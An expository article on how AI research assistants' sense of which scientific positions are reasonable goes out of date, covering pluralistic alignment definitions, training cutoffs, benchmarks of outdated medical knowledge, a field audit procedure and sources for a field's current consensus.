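# Keeping an AI's range of reasonable scientific positions current

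## What a reasonable range is and why it goes out of date

AI research assistants are language models, usually joined to a search tool, that scientists use to find literature, summarise it and answer questions about it. Many of those questions are not settled by the evidence, and informed people defend different answers. An assistant can pick one answer or lay out several. To lay out several, it has to judge which positions are credible at the time, and the positions it judges credible are its reasonable range on the question. New evidence changes which positions belong in that range, but the assistant's answers change only when somebody changes the assistant or gives it newer text.

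Doctors often give children who have had a urinary tract infection a low dose of antibiotics for months to prevent another. Cochrane, an international organisation that pools clinical trials into systematic reviews, has assessed whether this works four times under one title, *Long-term antibiotics for preventing recurrent urinary tract infection in children*. In 2001 its reviewers judged most of the published studies poorly designed and asked for large, double-blinded trials. They repeated the request in 2006. In 2011 the reviewers wrote that antibiotics "appear to reduce" the risk of a repeat infection, though the benefit is small and doctors must weigh it against the growth of resistant bacteria. The 2019 version uses the slightly weaker "may reduce". *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) includes this question in a dataset of medical questions whose verdicts have changed,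 and labels the change as one from "not enough information" to "supported". It dates the earlier verdict to 2011 but quotes the 2006 wording, so the verdict changed between 2006 and 2011.

Better trials changed the verdict, even though the estimated effect did not grow. In 2001 the pooled risk of recurrence on antibiotics was 0.36 times the risk without them, a large benefit that the reviewers did not trust. In 2011 the ratio was 0.75 across all trials, with a confidence interval (0.36 to 1.53) consistent with no effect, and 0.68 (0.48 to 0.95) in the trials at low risk of bias. Between the 2006 and 2011 versions, Jonathan Craig and colleagues published a placebo-controlled trial of 576 children, which MDedge covered. The number of children in Cochrane's comparison rose from 406 to 1,069 over the same period.

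### Reasonable answers and the window they form

The vocabulary comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, asked what it would mean for a model to represent many views, and they began with single answers. Let x be a question and y a possible answer. The answer is *correct* if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. It is *reasonable* if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. A developer may add restrictions on top, for safety for example. Write R for the set of all pairs of a question with a reasonable answer to it, and Y for all possible answers. The window for a question is then

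W(x) = {y ∈ Y | (x, y) ∈ R},

that is, every reasonable answer to x and nothing else. The name, Overton window, comes from political science, where it means the ideas that the public finds acceptable.

A model is *Overton-pluralistic* if its output for x is W(x). A single response can meet this definition if it includes the whole set. The model fails if it leaves out a reasonable answer or adds one from outside the window. A model is *distributionally pluralistic* with respect to a chosen population if it gives each answer as often as that population would. Suppose seven in ten specialists hold position A and three in ten hold B. Asked the question ten times, a distributionally pluralistic model answers A about seven times and B about three times. An Overton-pluralistic model gives both positions every time, so readers may think they have equal support. Sorensen and colleagues identify this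 risk of false balance and suggest stating the support or certainty behind each answer.

The definition of "reasonable" contains an "or". On a question of values the second half, agreement among people, does most of the work. On a scientific question both halves apply and they can disagree. The antibiotics case shows it. A Delphi panel is a group of experts who vote on statements, usually over several rounds, in search of agreement. The 2022 panel in *Management of Pediatric Urinary Tract Infections* settled on the statement that long-term antibiotics seem "to have no effect on the risk of UTI recurrence". Cochrane's reviewers, three years earlier, had said that they may reduce it. By the evidence test, "antibiotics lower the risk somewhat" is a reasonable position. By a count of heads on that panel it would probably do badly. (The case is not as stark as it looks, since the same statement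 lets doctors consider antibiotics for children with frequent infections or severe urinary reflux. The two groups might treat many children alike while disagreeing about what the trials show.)

A result from last month can have strong evidence but hardly any adherents, because hardly anyone has read it. An old theory can keep its adherents for years after the evidence stops supporting it. Both count as reasonable if a position needs only evidence or adherents to qualify, so whoever sets the rules has to decide whether either one alone should be enough.

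A reasonable range also depends on whose agreement counts. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that a claim of pluralism means little unless it specifies whose judgments define success. They surveyed work available up to October 2026 and found only four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria. All four used a broad population as the reference group, rather than a country or a social or demographic subgroup. A research assistant needs a still narrower group, the specialists in a field, so it can borrow the definitions but little tested practice.

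Sorensen and colleagues' W(x) depends only on the question, although the dictionary definition of the Overton window they quote in a footnote refers to ideas acceptable "at a given time". Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, write the window as W(t), a set that shifts as norms and values evolve. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) cites Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith's similar point that a spread of responses that was pluralistic at one date may not be pluralistic later. These points concern changing values, but a time index also works for changing evidence. Suppose W(x, t) is the set of reasonable answers to question x at date t, and A is the set of positions an assistant presents today. There is a reason to widen the range if A lacks a position in W(x, t), and a reason to narrow it if A includes a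 position that W(x, t) no longer contains. One range can need both corrections. If A matches W(x, t′) for some earlier date t′, the assistant is presenting the range that was reasonable at t′ instead of the current one.

The range of reasonable positions can widen as a science matures. Physicists once explained superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, mainly by vibrations of the crystal lattice that bind electrons into pairs. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) describes how, for high-temperature superconductors, this explanation dominated early on but new materials and techniques led to rival hypotheses, with a different balance for each family of materials. The study used language models to read the literature, and it warns that such a reading can inherit the literature's biases. Still, an assistant that relied only on the early literature would offer too few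 positions, even if each one was respectable.

### How a language model holds what it knows

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into a prediction. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes what ends up in the weights as a lossy, biased compression of the training text. The weights contain no list of positions that an editor could correct. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and ordinary conversation does not change them. The developer usually states a training cutoff, the date when the training data ends.

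After pretraining and before release, a model is trained further on example answers to instructions and on people's preferences between answers. This later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so Lin rejects the view that it is a filter over a neutral store of knowledge.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) put 434 short questions on contested topics to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, five times each, before and after the training that follows pretraining. Before this later training, the model mostly said yes or no, and its answer varied between attempts. Afterwards, it mostly gave both sides in one response. The researchers then got very similar responses from the earlier version using only example answers and some hints about content. So the later training seems to have taught the model to present together positions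 it had already learned from the pretraining text. Llama 2 is a small and old model, and developers now put much more into later training, so this division may be less clear today. If it still roughly holds, an assistant can be very good at presenting a range of positions that is out of date.

A model can also use information that is not in its weights. Anything in its input, such as the conversation or an attached paper, affects its answer for as long as it stays there. A product may keep databases and document indexes outside the model. Retrieval means searching these or the web when someone asks a question and copying the results into the input, so a paper can affect answers the same day it is published. Lin criticises publishers' policies that attribute gaps in a model's knowledge simply to the training cutoff, when much depends on how the whole system finds and checks information. Retrieval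 alone does not guarantee a correct answer, though. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) shows that an outdated document in the input can cause a model to get a question wrong that it answers correctly without the document.

The training cutoff only partly explains why a model's weights are out of date. Most of the newer verdicts in Vladika and colleagues' dataset predate the cutoffs of the models they tested, yet the models still often gave the older verdict. One likely reason is that older reviews appear more often in the training data. Vladika and colleagues counted how often the titles of Cochrane reviews occur in Dolma, the open training corpus of a model called OLMo, and the counts fall almost steadily from the earliest reviews to the latest. Older reviews have had more time than their replacements to be mentioned on news sites, in later papers and on health pages.

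The text a model learns from can lag behind the evidence. Lashkar and Nahata (2026), in *Antibiotic Stewardship in Pediatric Urinary Tract Infections*, compared thirteen active guidelines and found that most predate three recent trials of treatment length. Most guidelines now reserve long-term preventive antibiotics for high-risk children, but doctors still prescribe them where evidence of benefit is absent or marginal. A model trained on all this text is exposed to the old practice along with the new advice.

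### A missing fact and an outdated range

An assistant may not know about a trial that came out last week. If a user asks about the trial by name, a well-behaved assistant can say that it isn't familiar with it or look it up, so the user can find out what the assistant is missing.

An outdated range is harder to notice. An assistant whose view of the antibiotics question dates from 2006 would reply that the evidence is too weak to say and that the field needs large, double-blinded trials. This sounds like scientific caution, and in 2006 it was Cochrane's own conclusion. The reply is coherent, with no obvious gap or sign of its date, so the user has no cue to search for more.

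The two problems can also occur separately. Many new facts don't change the range, because one more small trial on a question that has already been studied many times rarely makes a position credible or discredits one. Conversely, an assistant may be able to describe a decisive trial when asked about it, but still answer the general question without taking it into account. Adding the fact would not help in that case, because the assistant already has it.

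The nearest measurements concern simple facts, such as who coaches a football team. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) notes that models give outdated answers as fluently and confidently as correct ones. It separates answers that used to be true, such as a former coach of Paris Saint-Germain, from answers that match nobody in the records. Across six models, checks based on the model's confidence, consistency or apparent truthfulness did barely better than chance at identifying facts that had changed since the cutoff. An outdated range of positions is unlikely to be any easier to detect, because there is no single right answer to look up, as there is for a team's coach, and a stale answer may be wrong only in what it leaves out or in how much weight it gives each side.

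### When a whole field asks the same assistant

When a researcher relies on an old textbook and gets something wrong, colleagues who learned from other books and teachers may catch the mistake, or at least won't all share it. When a large part of a field relies on the same AI assistant, those researchers make the same mistakes.

One such mistake is to drop a position that deserved more work. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (2026) raises the worry that language models could lead science down "locally valid paths" that rest on wrong theoretical assumptions. The paper draws on the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued that scientists should preserve competing theories so that they have several ways to explain the same phenomena. This view has less support than its popularity suggests. The question is hard to test on real science, so the support comes mostly from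 historical cases, and newer work uses simulated communities whose members exchange evidence.

The opposite mistake is to keep treating a refuted position as reasonable. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answers confidently from a claim without properly accounting for the claim's later correction or retraction. One example doesn't show how common this is, but it does show that a journal's retraction notice may not reach the model.

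Wrongly dropping a scientific position is harder to correct than wrongly keeping one. People who keep testing a refuted idea waste effort, but they also produce more evidence against it. If people stop hearing about an idea that is still plausible, nobody runs the experiment that would revive it. This is some reason to remove positions more slowly than we add them, at least in basic research. The balance is less clear in medicine, because delay can harm patients. A child whose doctor trusts an outdated conclusion may take antibiotics for months with little benefit and perhaps develop resistant bacteria. One update to a shared assistant can reach people who would otherwise wait years for a new guideline, so it can spread a correction or a mistake quickly.

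Keeping a range current therefore takes several steps, in order. The maintainers first have to find out how far behind the assistant is, and on which questions. They then need to establish where the field stands now and decide, by a stated rule, which positions enter, lose standing or return. How much of that weighing they can leave to the model depends on how well models judge new evidence. Once they know what should change, they can update the system by supplying new literature through retrieval, retraining or editing the model, and giving superseded findings less weight. Finally, they need to test whether the assistant's answers moved to the new range and whether anything else moved with them.

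## Measuring how far behind a model is

A model can be behind for several reasons at once, and each needs its own measurement. Developers stop collecting training text some time before they release a model, and people keep using it for months afterwards. The model's coverage of a subject may also end earlier than the cutoff the developer states. Even within the period it covers, the model may have learned recent findings poorly because little text mentioned them.

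Most of this adds up in days. Let u be the day of use, r the release date, c the stated cutoff and e the effective cutoff, the date up to which testing shows that the model knows a given subject. On day u, the model's knowledge of the subject is

u − e = (u − r) + (r − c) + (c − e)

days old. The terms on the right are the time since release, the gap between cutoff and release, and the gap between the stated and the effective cutoff. Whatever changed in the field during those u − e days is missing from the model's weights. Thin coverage doesn't fit into the sum. It lowers the chance that the model absorbed a finding from before e, and that chance has to be measured as a rate.

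### From the cutoff to the day of use

For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026. Jozefiak's (2026) table of dates for 20 models, *How stale is your AI?*, lists its release date as 3 September, so the model was 126 days behind at launch.

By 5 December another 93 days had passed, so the model's training data had ended 219 days earlier. This gap grows for as long as anyone runs the model. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, also offers GPT-6 Astra, and its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 8 September 2027 as the earliest date it might retire the model. A laboratory that built its assistant there and never changed the model could by then be using one whose training data ended 496 days earlier.

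Other developers' models started out between two and about six months behind, based on the main date each developer gives. If a developer names only a month, the gap in the table starts at the end of that month.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Behind at launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 126 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | about 2 months |
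| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | October 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains | 2 September 2026 | about 5 months, or about 19 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 1 February 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 192 days |

The Claude cutoffs come from Anthropic's *Models overview* and, for Fable 5.1, from its *Claude Fable 5.1* page. Anthropic (2026) gives the release months of the 5.5 models in its Transparency Hub. The Gemini cutoffs come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* page, and Jozefiak gives the Gemini release date and Grok's cutoff and release date. A new version doesn't always have newer knowledge, since Claude Fable 5.2 has the same June 2026 cutoff as its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

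Many models have no published cutoff date. In mid-September 2026, Jozefiak could find one for only ten of the 20 models, and for none from Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba. That count may be slightly low, since it leaves out Gemini 3.8 Flash, for which Google DeepMind gives a date. Anyone who builds an assistant on a model without a published date has to estimate the cutoff by testing.

### What a stated cutoff covers

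Developers do not all define a cutoff the same way. Anthropic gives two dates, one for the end of the training data and one for the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most complete and reliable. Both are June 2026 for Fable 5.1. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of the training data at July 2025. Jozefiak's table lists the July date, so a researcher relying on it would expect the model to be sound on five months of literature that it covers only patchily.

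Google DeepMind gives two knowledge cutoffs for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 14 months apart, depending on the subject. Users can expect newer information in some domains, but in others the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, as it does for the rest of the Gemini 3 family. Google (2026) gives the same cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro in a summary of its training data and adds that it may update models periodically. So 3.8 Flash may be an older base model with later additions in certain subjects, though that is a guess. An immunologist or a number theorist needs to know the cutoff for their own field, but nobody publishes cutoffs by field.

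### Dating a model from its training text

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" and a way to find one without seeing the training data. Their method relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it)),

so a text to which the model assigns high probability has low perplexity. If a model learned mostly from the 2019 version of an encyclopedia article, the 2019 wording should have lower perplexity than the 2023 wording.

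The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They ran the first 512 tokens of each version through a model, dropped the most extreme 2.5% of scores at either end, and averaged the rest by month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Around 100 articles gave the same cutoff as the full set, which makes the method practical for a small field. Larger and smaller versions of the same model gave the same month, so making a model larger does not make its knowledge newer.

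The method worked almost perfectly for models trained on the Pile, an open dataset from 2020. Their perplexity dipped sharply at March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. For newer models, the effective cutoff matched the date of the Wikipedia copy less closely. The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff fell in mid-2019.

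Cheng and colleagues then searched the training data and found two reasons for this. The first was old web copies. Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a 2023 crawl contains many copies of years-old versions of Wikipedia articles. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. The second was failed deduplication. Developers try to remove repeated documents, but their filters missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers, so the data could contain many copies of an old version and only one of the new. A comparison between two versions of a model called Pythia supports this account. Pythia's training data, the Pile, deliberately includes its 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. The version of Pythia trained on a deduplicated Pile, without those extra copies, had an earlier effective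 cutoff.

All of these models are several generations old, and developers may have improved their filtering since. The method also measures how familiar a model is with a wording, which is only indirect evidence of what it would answer.

### Dating a model from its answers

Measuring perplexity requires the probabilities that a model assigns to a text, which outsiders generally have only for open models. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tests models with questions instead, so it also works on commercial models. Its 1,713 questions cover news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven a week, and nobody could have answered them reliably before the events happened. One is about who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it agrees with the correct answer, and these scores matched those of two human annotators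 well.

To find the cutoff, the researchers put the scores in date order and look for sudden drops. Their algorithm fits a series of flat levels to the scores, choosing the break dates that minimise the total error plus a fixed penalty for each break. It therefore adds a break only where doing so reduces the error by more than the penalty. They count refusals separately, because a developer may have trained a model to decline questions about recent events even if its training data included text about them.

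Some stated cutoffs matched the test results. GPT-4o's scores dropped in October 2023, exactly when OpenAI said its data ended, and Grok-4's fell from November 2024, also as stated. OpenAI gives a mid-2024 cutoff for its open model GPT-OSS-120B, but that model's scores dropped in September 2023, about ten months earlier. After the drop it still gave answers to about two thirds of the questions, mostly wrong ones. But its average before the drop was only 0.72 out of 2, so its recall of news was already poor. It may have been trained on text from 2024 and retained too little of it to affect its scores.

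Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, and the second is close to its stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that double drops like this reflect separate training phases, but in their results at least eleven models, from nine developers, show their first drop on 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies probably didn't all end a training phase in the same fortnight. The questions may get harder from that point on, or there may be less of the web text that all the companies draw on. Either way, the last drop looks like the better estimate of a cutoff.

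A third of the questions come from one British newspaper, *The Independent*, and many concern deaths, sport and politics, so the effective cutoff they produce is for news. Pęzik and colleagues describe one technical case. They asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The model used older, less protective American thresholds, although 15 micrograms had become the European Union's limit in February 2024. Its answer didn't indicate that the standard it used might be out of date.

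### Cochrane verdicts that changed

To test whether a model gives outdated scientific verdicts, researchers need questions whose answers have changed. Vladika and colleagues took theirs from the abstracts of 16,501 Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024. A language model turned each objective into a question and labelled the review's conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", producing a dataset called MedRevQA. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions at least twice, and the verdict had changed on 512 of them, or one in three. Those 512 form a second dataset, MedChangeQA, and two annotators, one of them a physician, checked every label in it.

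Among the older verdicts, 237 were "not enough information", 152 were "supported" and 123 were "refuted". Among the latest, the counts are 160, 221 and 131. Because all 512 verdicts changed, 237 questions went from not having enough evidence to having an answer, 160 went the other way, and 115 switched between supported and refuted. Newer evidence therefore made the answer less certain in 31% of cases. A maintainer who looks only for questions that research has settled will miss the ones where the assistant's range of positions now needs to widen.

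Vladika and colleagues asked eight models the 512 questions without giving them any documents to consult. The models chose the outdated label from 32.0% of the time (OLMo 2) to 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3), and the researchers conclude that all eight rely on outdated knowledge. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because a model choosing at random among the three labels would pick the outdated one 33.3% of the time on average. With 512 questions, its result would usually fall between 29% and 37%, and five of the eight models are in that range.

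The other three (GPT-4o, Mistral 24B and DeepSeek-V3) are above it, but that may be because they tend to answer cautiously. A model with no knowledge of the reviews that answered "not enough information" to every question would match the outdated label 46% of the time and the latest label only 31% of the time.

The paper also reports macro recall, which avoids this problem. It is the share of questions the model labels correctly, computed separately for each of the three correct labels and then averaged. A model that ignores the question scores one third on average, whichever label it favours. The eight models score 35% to 40% against the outdated verdicts and 31% to 39% against the latest ones. All but Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 score lower against the latest verdicts. Most of the models therefore seem to lean towards the old verdicts, but only by a few points, and for any single model the difference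 could be noise.

The eight models were generally poor at this kind of question, with macro recall between 38% and 46% on the full set of 16,501 questions. The average score of five of the models was also lower on material from every year after 2016 than on material from any year before it, and the training cutoff cannot explain this for most of those years.

### Guidelines that changed

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, with a design that makes guessing easier to spot. The researchers gathered guidelines that the same organisation had issued on the same topic at different times, and used language models to find recommendations that differed between an older version and the latest one. The resulting benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions. Each offers the current recommendation, the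 outdated one, two plausible recommendations that match neither guideline, and "I don't know".

GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and either of the two invented ones only 2.9%. If its mistakes had been guesses, it would have chosen the invented options about twice as often as the outdated one, but it chose them about a fifth as often. This may be partly because the invented options were less convincing than advice that a medical society once gave. Still, the gap is so wide that GPT-5 very probably learned the old recommendations and sometimes still gives them. Smaller models appear to guess more. Qwen2.5-7B picked an outdated recommendation 23.8% of the time and an invented one 16.1%.

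A stronger model isn't necessarily less outdated. GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model tested, chose the current recommendation for only 45.0% of the questions, but it answered that it didn't know for another 36.7%. Of the answers that matched either the current or the outdated guideline, 14% of GPT-4o's were outdated, compared with 18% of GPT-5's.

Guan and colleagues then grouped the questions by the year of the newest guideline. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the model's stated cutoff, which is the pattern thin coverage would produce. The researchers suggest the same explanation as for Cochrane reviews, that older guidance appears more often in the training text. By contrast, hundreds of outlets report a news event within days, which may be why Pęzik and colleagues saw sudden drops. A single effective cutoff can therefore mislead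 for a scientific field, and a measure of how accuracy changes with the age of the finding is more useful. An assistant may be good on what its field concluded eight years ago, fair on what it concluded three years ago, and poor on the year before its cutoff.

Search tools had mixed effects. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 access to two sets of biomedical research tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni. GPT-5's accuracy on current recommendations rose by 5.6 points with ToolUniverse and fell by 3.2 with Biomni. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by about one point with ToolUniverse and rose by about one point with Biomni. (GPT-5's accuracy without tools was 79.7% in this experiment but 70.7% in the main test, so the changes are comparable only with each other.) In one failure the researchers examined closely, the tools retrieved the right guideline along with other documents that conflicted with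 it.

### Whether a model can date its own knowledge

When a user asks for the current view on a question, the model has to work out what the current date is. The easiest check is to ask the model for its own cutoff, but the answer is often wrong. Pęzik and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before the drop in its scores and almost three years before the cutoff stated by its developer. Grok-4 gave late 2023, about a year too early, and GPT-4o was right. The wrong answers are mostly too early, perhaps because models have seen so little text about the last months before their cutoff.

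Guan and colleagues tested whether models can match a recommendation to the period when it was in force. They repeated some questions with the older guideline's year instead of the newer one's, so that the older recommendation became the right answer. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on the current recommendations. GPT-5 has retained old advice without reliably linking it to a date, since it sometimes gives that advice when asked about the latest guideline but often fails to give it when asked about the older one.

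A stricter test used cases with exactly two versions of a guideline. For every year from 2000 to 2026, the researchers asked whether the model agreed with the old statement and with the new one, according to the most recent guideline at the time. A model that dated the change correctly would agree with the old statement until the year of the change and with the new one from then on. GPT-5 did this in 3.6% of cases (probably two of 55, judging by the percentages). In another 5.5% it switched cleanly but in the wrong year, and in 12.7% it endorsed the new statement for every year, including years before it was issued. In most of the rest, its answers flipped back and forth between neighbouring years. The three small models in the test never got the year of the change right.

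TempoMed-Bench names the guideline and its year in the question, but most researchers who use an assistant won't. A score from such questions may overstate how well the model answers in practice, and a maintainer should account for this when wording a test.

### An audit of one field

A research group can estimate in a day or two how far behind its assistant is. The steps below combine these studies' methods and avoid some of their problems.

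1. Write down the developer's stated cutoff, the release date and today's date, and work out the days between them. If the developer gives separate dates for the end of the training data and for reliable knowledge, use the earlier one. Don't ask the model.

2. Collect about 40 questions on which the field's position has changed, with the date of each change. Successive versions of a review or a guideline are the easiest source. Spread the changes over ten years, with at least ten from the two years before the cutoff, and include some questions on which the evidence got weaker. Add ten questions on which nothing has changed. If the model does badly on those as well, it is weak in the field generally and the audit can't say much about its age.

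3. Give each question five options: the current position, the previous one, two that nobody has held, and "I don't know". For antibiotics after a urinary infection, the current option would be that they may lower the risk of another infection a little, and the previous one that the evidence is too weak to say. The invented ones could be that they raise the risk, or that they prevent nearly all repeat infections. Leave out dates and the names of guidelines. Turn search off, shuffle the options, and ask every question three times.

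4. Group the answers by the year in which the position changed, and see where the share of current answers begins to fall. Then compare how often the model picks the previous position with how often it picks each invented one. If the previous position is well ahead, the model has probably learned it and not replaced it. If all three are about level, the model is guessing.

5. Ask the same questions again without options, in the form "Which positions do specialists defend on this?" Note each current position that is missing from the reply, and each abandoned one that the reply presents as live. Multiple choice can't detect a missing position, because the options supply it.

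6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with search on, using the same product and settings as the group's researchers, and again whenever the developer changes the model.

With 40 questions, the share of current answers has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and the figures for single years are much rougher. An audit of this size can distinguish a model that is current on two thirds of a field's recent changes from one that is current on a third, but it can't rank two good models. The list of questions on which the model gave the old position is more useful than the score, because it shows where somebody now has to establish what the field thinks.

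## Establishing where a field stands now

Before anyone can correct an assistant's outdated answers, someone has to write down what good answers would contain today. This reference range is a dated list of the positions a field treats as reasonable, with a source for each. A useful entry gives the question, each position in a sentence, the evidence for it, and how certain that evidence is. It also records roughly what share of specialists hold each position, who those specialists are, and when someone last searched the literature.

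Maintainers can use published reviews, expert surveys, assessment bodies, citation patterns and, increasingly, AI systems that read the literature. None of these is both fast and dependable, and the most respected can be years out of date.

### Reviews and how quickly they age

*A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials* (Antman, Lau and colleagues, 1992) is the classic measurement of this lag. It compared the trial evidence for each heart attack treatment with what experts were recommending in review articles and textbook chapters. The researchers pooled the trials again each time a new one appeared, a method called cumulative meta-analysis, to find when the evidence first showed that a treatment worked. They then checked how long the experts took to recommend it.

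Rennie and Chalmers quote the results in the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*. Thrombolytic drugs dissolve the clot that causes a heart attack. The pooled trials could have shown that they worked 13 years before more than half the experts began to recommend them. For antiplatelet drugs, which help prevent clots, the delay was ten years, six of them after a meta-analysis had appeared. Experts also overlooked evidence from the pooled trials that one class of drugs for irregular heartbeat increased deaths.

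Some of that delay is apparent only in hindsight. Nobody was pooling the trials year by year at the time, and retesting the total after every trial raises the chance of a false positive, so a cautious expert could reasonably have waited for more data. But this doesn't justify the whole delay. Seven years after the trials had established a reduction in deaths of about 20%, at a significance level of 0.001, 14 reviews still left the treatment out or called it experimental. A reference range based on textbooks would have had the same gap.

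Even systematic reviews go out of date. Shojania and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, followed 100 good reviews of treatments, published from 1995 to 2005, and looked for signals that each needed an update. A signal could be a change in statistical significance, a change of at least 50% in the size of an effect, or new information about harm. Half the reviews had a signal within 5.5 years of publication, 23% within two years, and 7% by the day of publication. Reviews on heart disease and reviews whose trials had conflicting results went out of date faster.

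Shojania and colleagues also counted from the date the reviewers finished searching. Only 11% of reviews had a signal within two years of that date, about half the figure counted from publication. Much of the ageing therefore happens while the reviewers write and the journal edits. A maintainer should date a review by its last search, which is usually in the methods section, rather than by its publication year.

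A living review is supposed to stay current by adding new studies as they appear. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the best examples, the Pan American Health Organization's review of COVID-19 treatments, which went through 48 updates and grew from 44 studies to 924 trials. But the paper also cites a survey of 76 living reviews with a median of just two versions each. Among those with a planned schedule, 42% had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update, and none carried a notice that it had stopped.

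Cochrane's record during the pandemic was similar. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, found 25 living reviews, 13 of which had not been updated by June 2023. The median time from search to publication was 152 days. The researchers checked 16 of the reviews against a list of trials maintained by an Australian guideline group. The reviews had dealt with 118 trials, but another 119 that looked eligible were missing. The review authors they interviewed mostly thought their conclusions still held, and they may be right, because a missing trial doesn't always change an answer. Readers couldn't tell, though, because only one of the 20 reviews still labelled as living showed the studies found after publication.

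The date of the last search shows how current a review is, even if its title calls it "living". A maintainer can update an old review by running the same search again from that date, but one search may not be enough. Natarajan and colleagues describe three groups that searched separately for trials of long COVID treatments. Only about a quarter of the trials were found by all three groups.

### Asking the experts

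A survey can be finished in weeks and measures how many specialists hold each position, which a review of trials does not. But the result depends heavily on whom the researchers ask. Doran and Zimmerman's 2009 survey, *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, asked Earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Of all respondents, 82% said yes, as did 75 of 77 climatologists who published mostly on climate and 48 of 103 economic geologists. Any of these figures could be presented as expert opinion, but the climatologists are clearly the right group for a question about the cause of warming, because they work with the evidence.

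The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would become fully automatable by 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, yet the answers are 69 years apart. The survey also dates from 2023, so it is poor evidence of what AI researchers believe now.

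There is no accepted figure for how large a share of a field must hold a position for it to count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues write "significant swaths" without giving a number. A small survey can't support a precise threshold anyway. If 5% of a field holds a position, a random sample of 20 specialists will miss it 36% of the time (0.95 to the power 20), and it takes a sample of at least 59 to bring that chance below 5%. It seems better to record every position that turns up, with its share and the number of people asked, and to use a separate rule to decide which positions to add or remove.

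Medicine suits these methods because it has thousands of specialists per disease, registered trials and organisations that pool the results. AI alignment has almost none of this. Only a few dozen people work on some of its open questions, so 5% of them may be two close colleagues. Much of the work appears as preprints, company reports and forum posts, and the experiments often use models that developers soon replace. A few companies employ many of the specialists and control access to the strongest models.

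Choosing whom to survey is also harder in alignment. Many people enter the field because they already think advanced AI is dangerous, so a survey of alignment researchers will probably overstate support for that view among everyone competent to judge it. Machine learning researchers are a broader population, but many of them haven't read the arguments. A maintainer can report results for the two populations separately and, because alignment is a small field, can ask every active research group instead of sampling. Support for a position from two research groups with different employers and methods is then more informative than a percentage.

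### Assessment bodies

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, produces the most thorough statement of where any field stands. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) note in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* that the panel's sixth assessment ran from 2015 to 2023, with more than 700 selected authors and thousands of expert reviewers, and that the seventh will end in 2029 or 2030. Authors and member governments together approve the summaries for policymakers.

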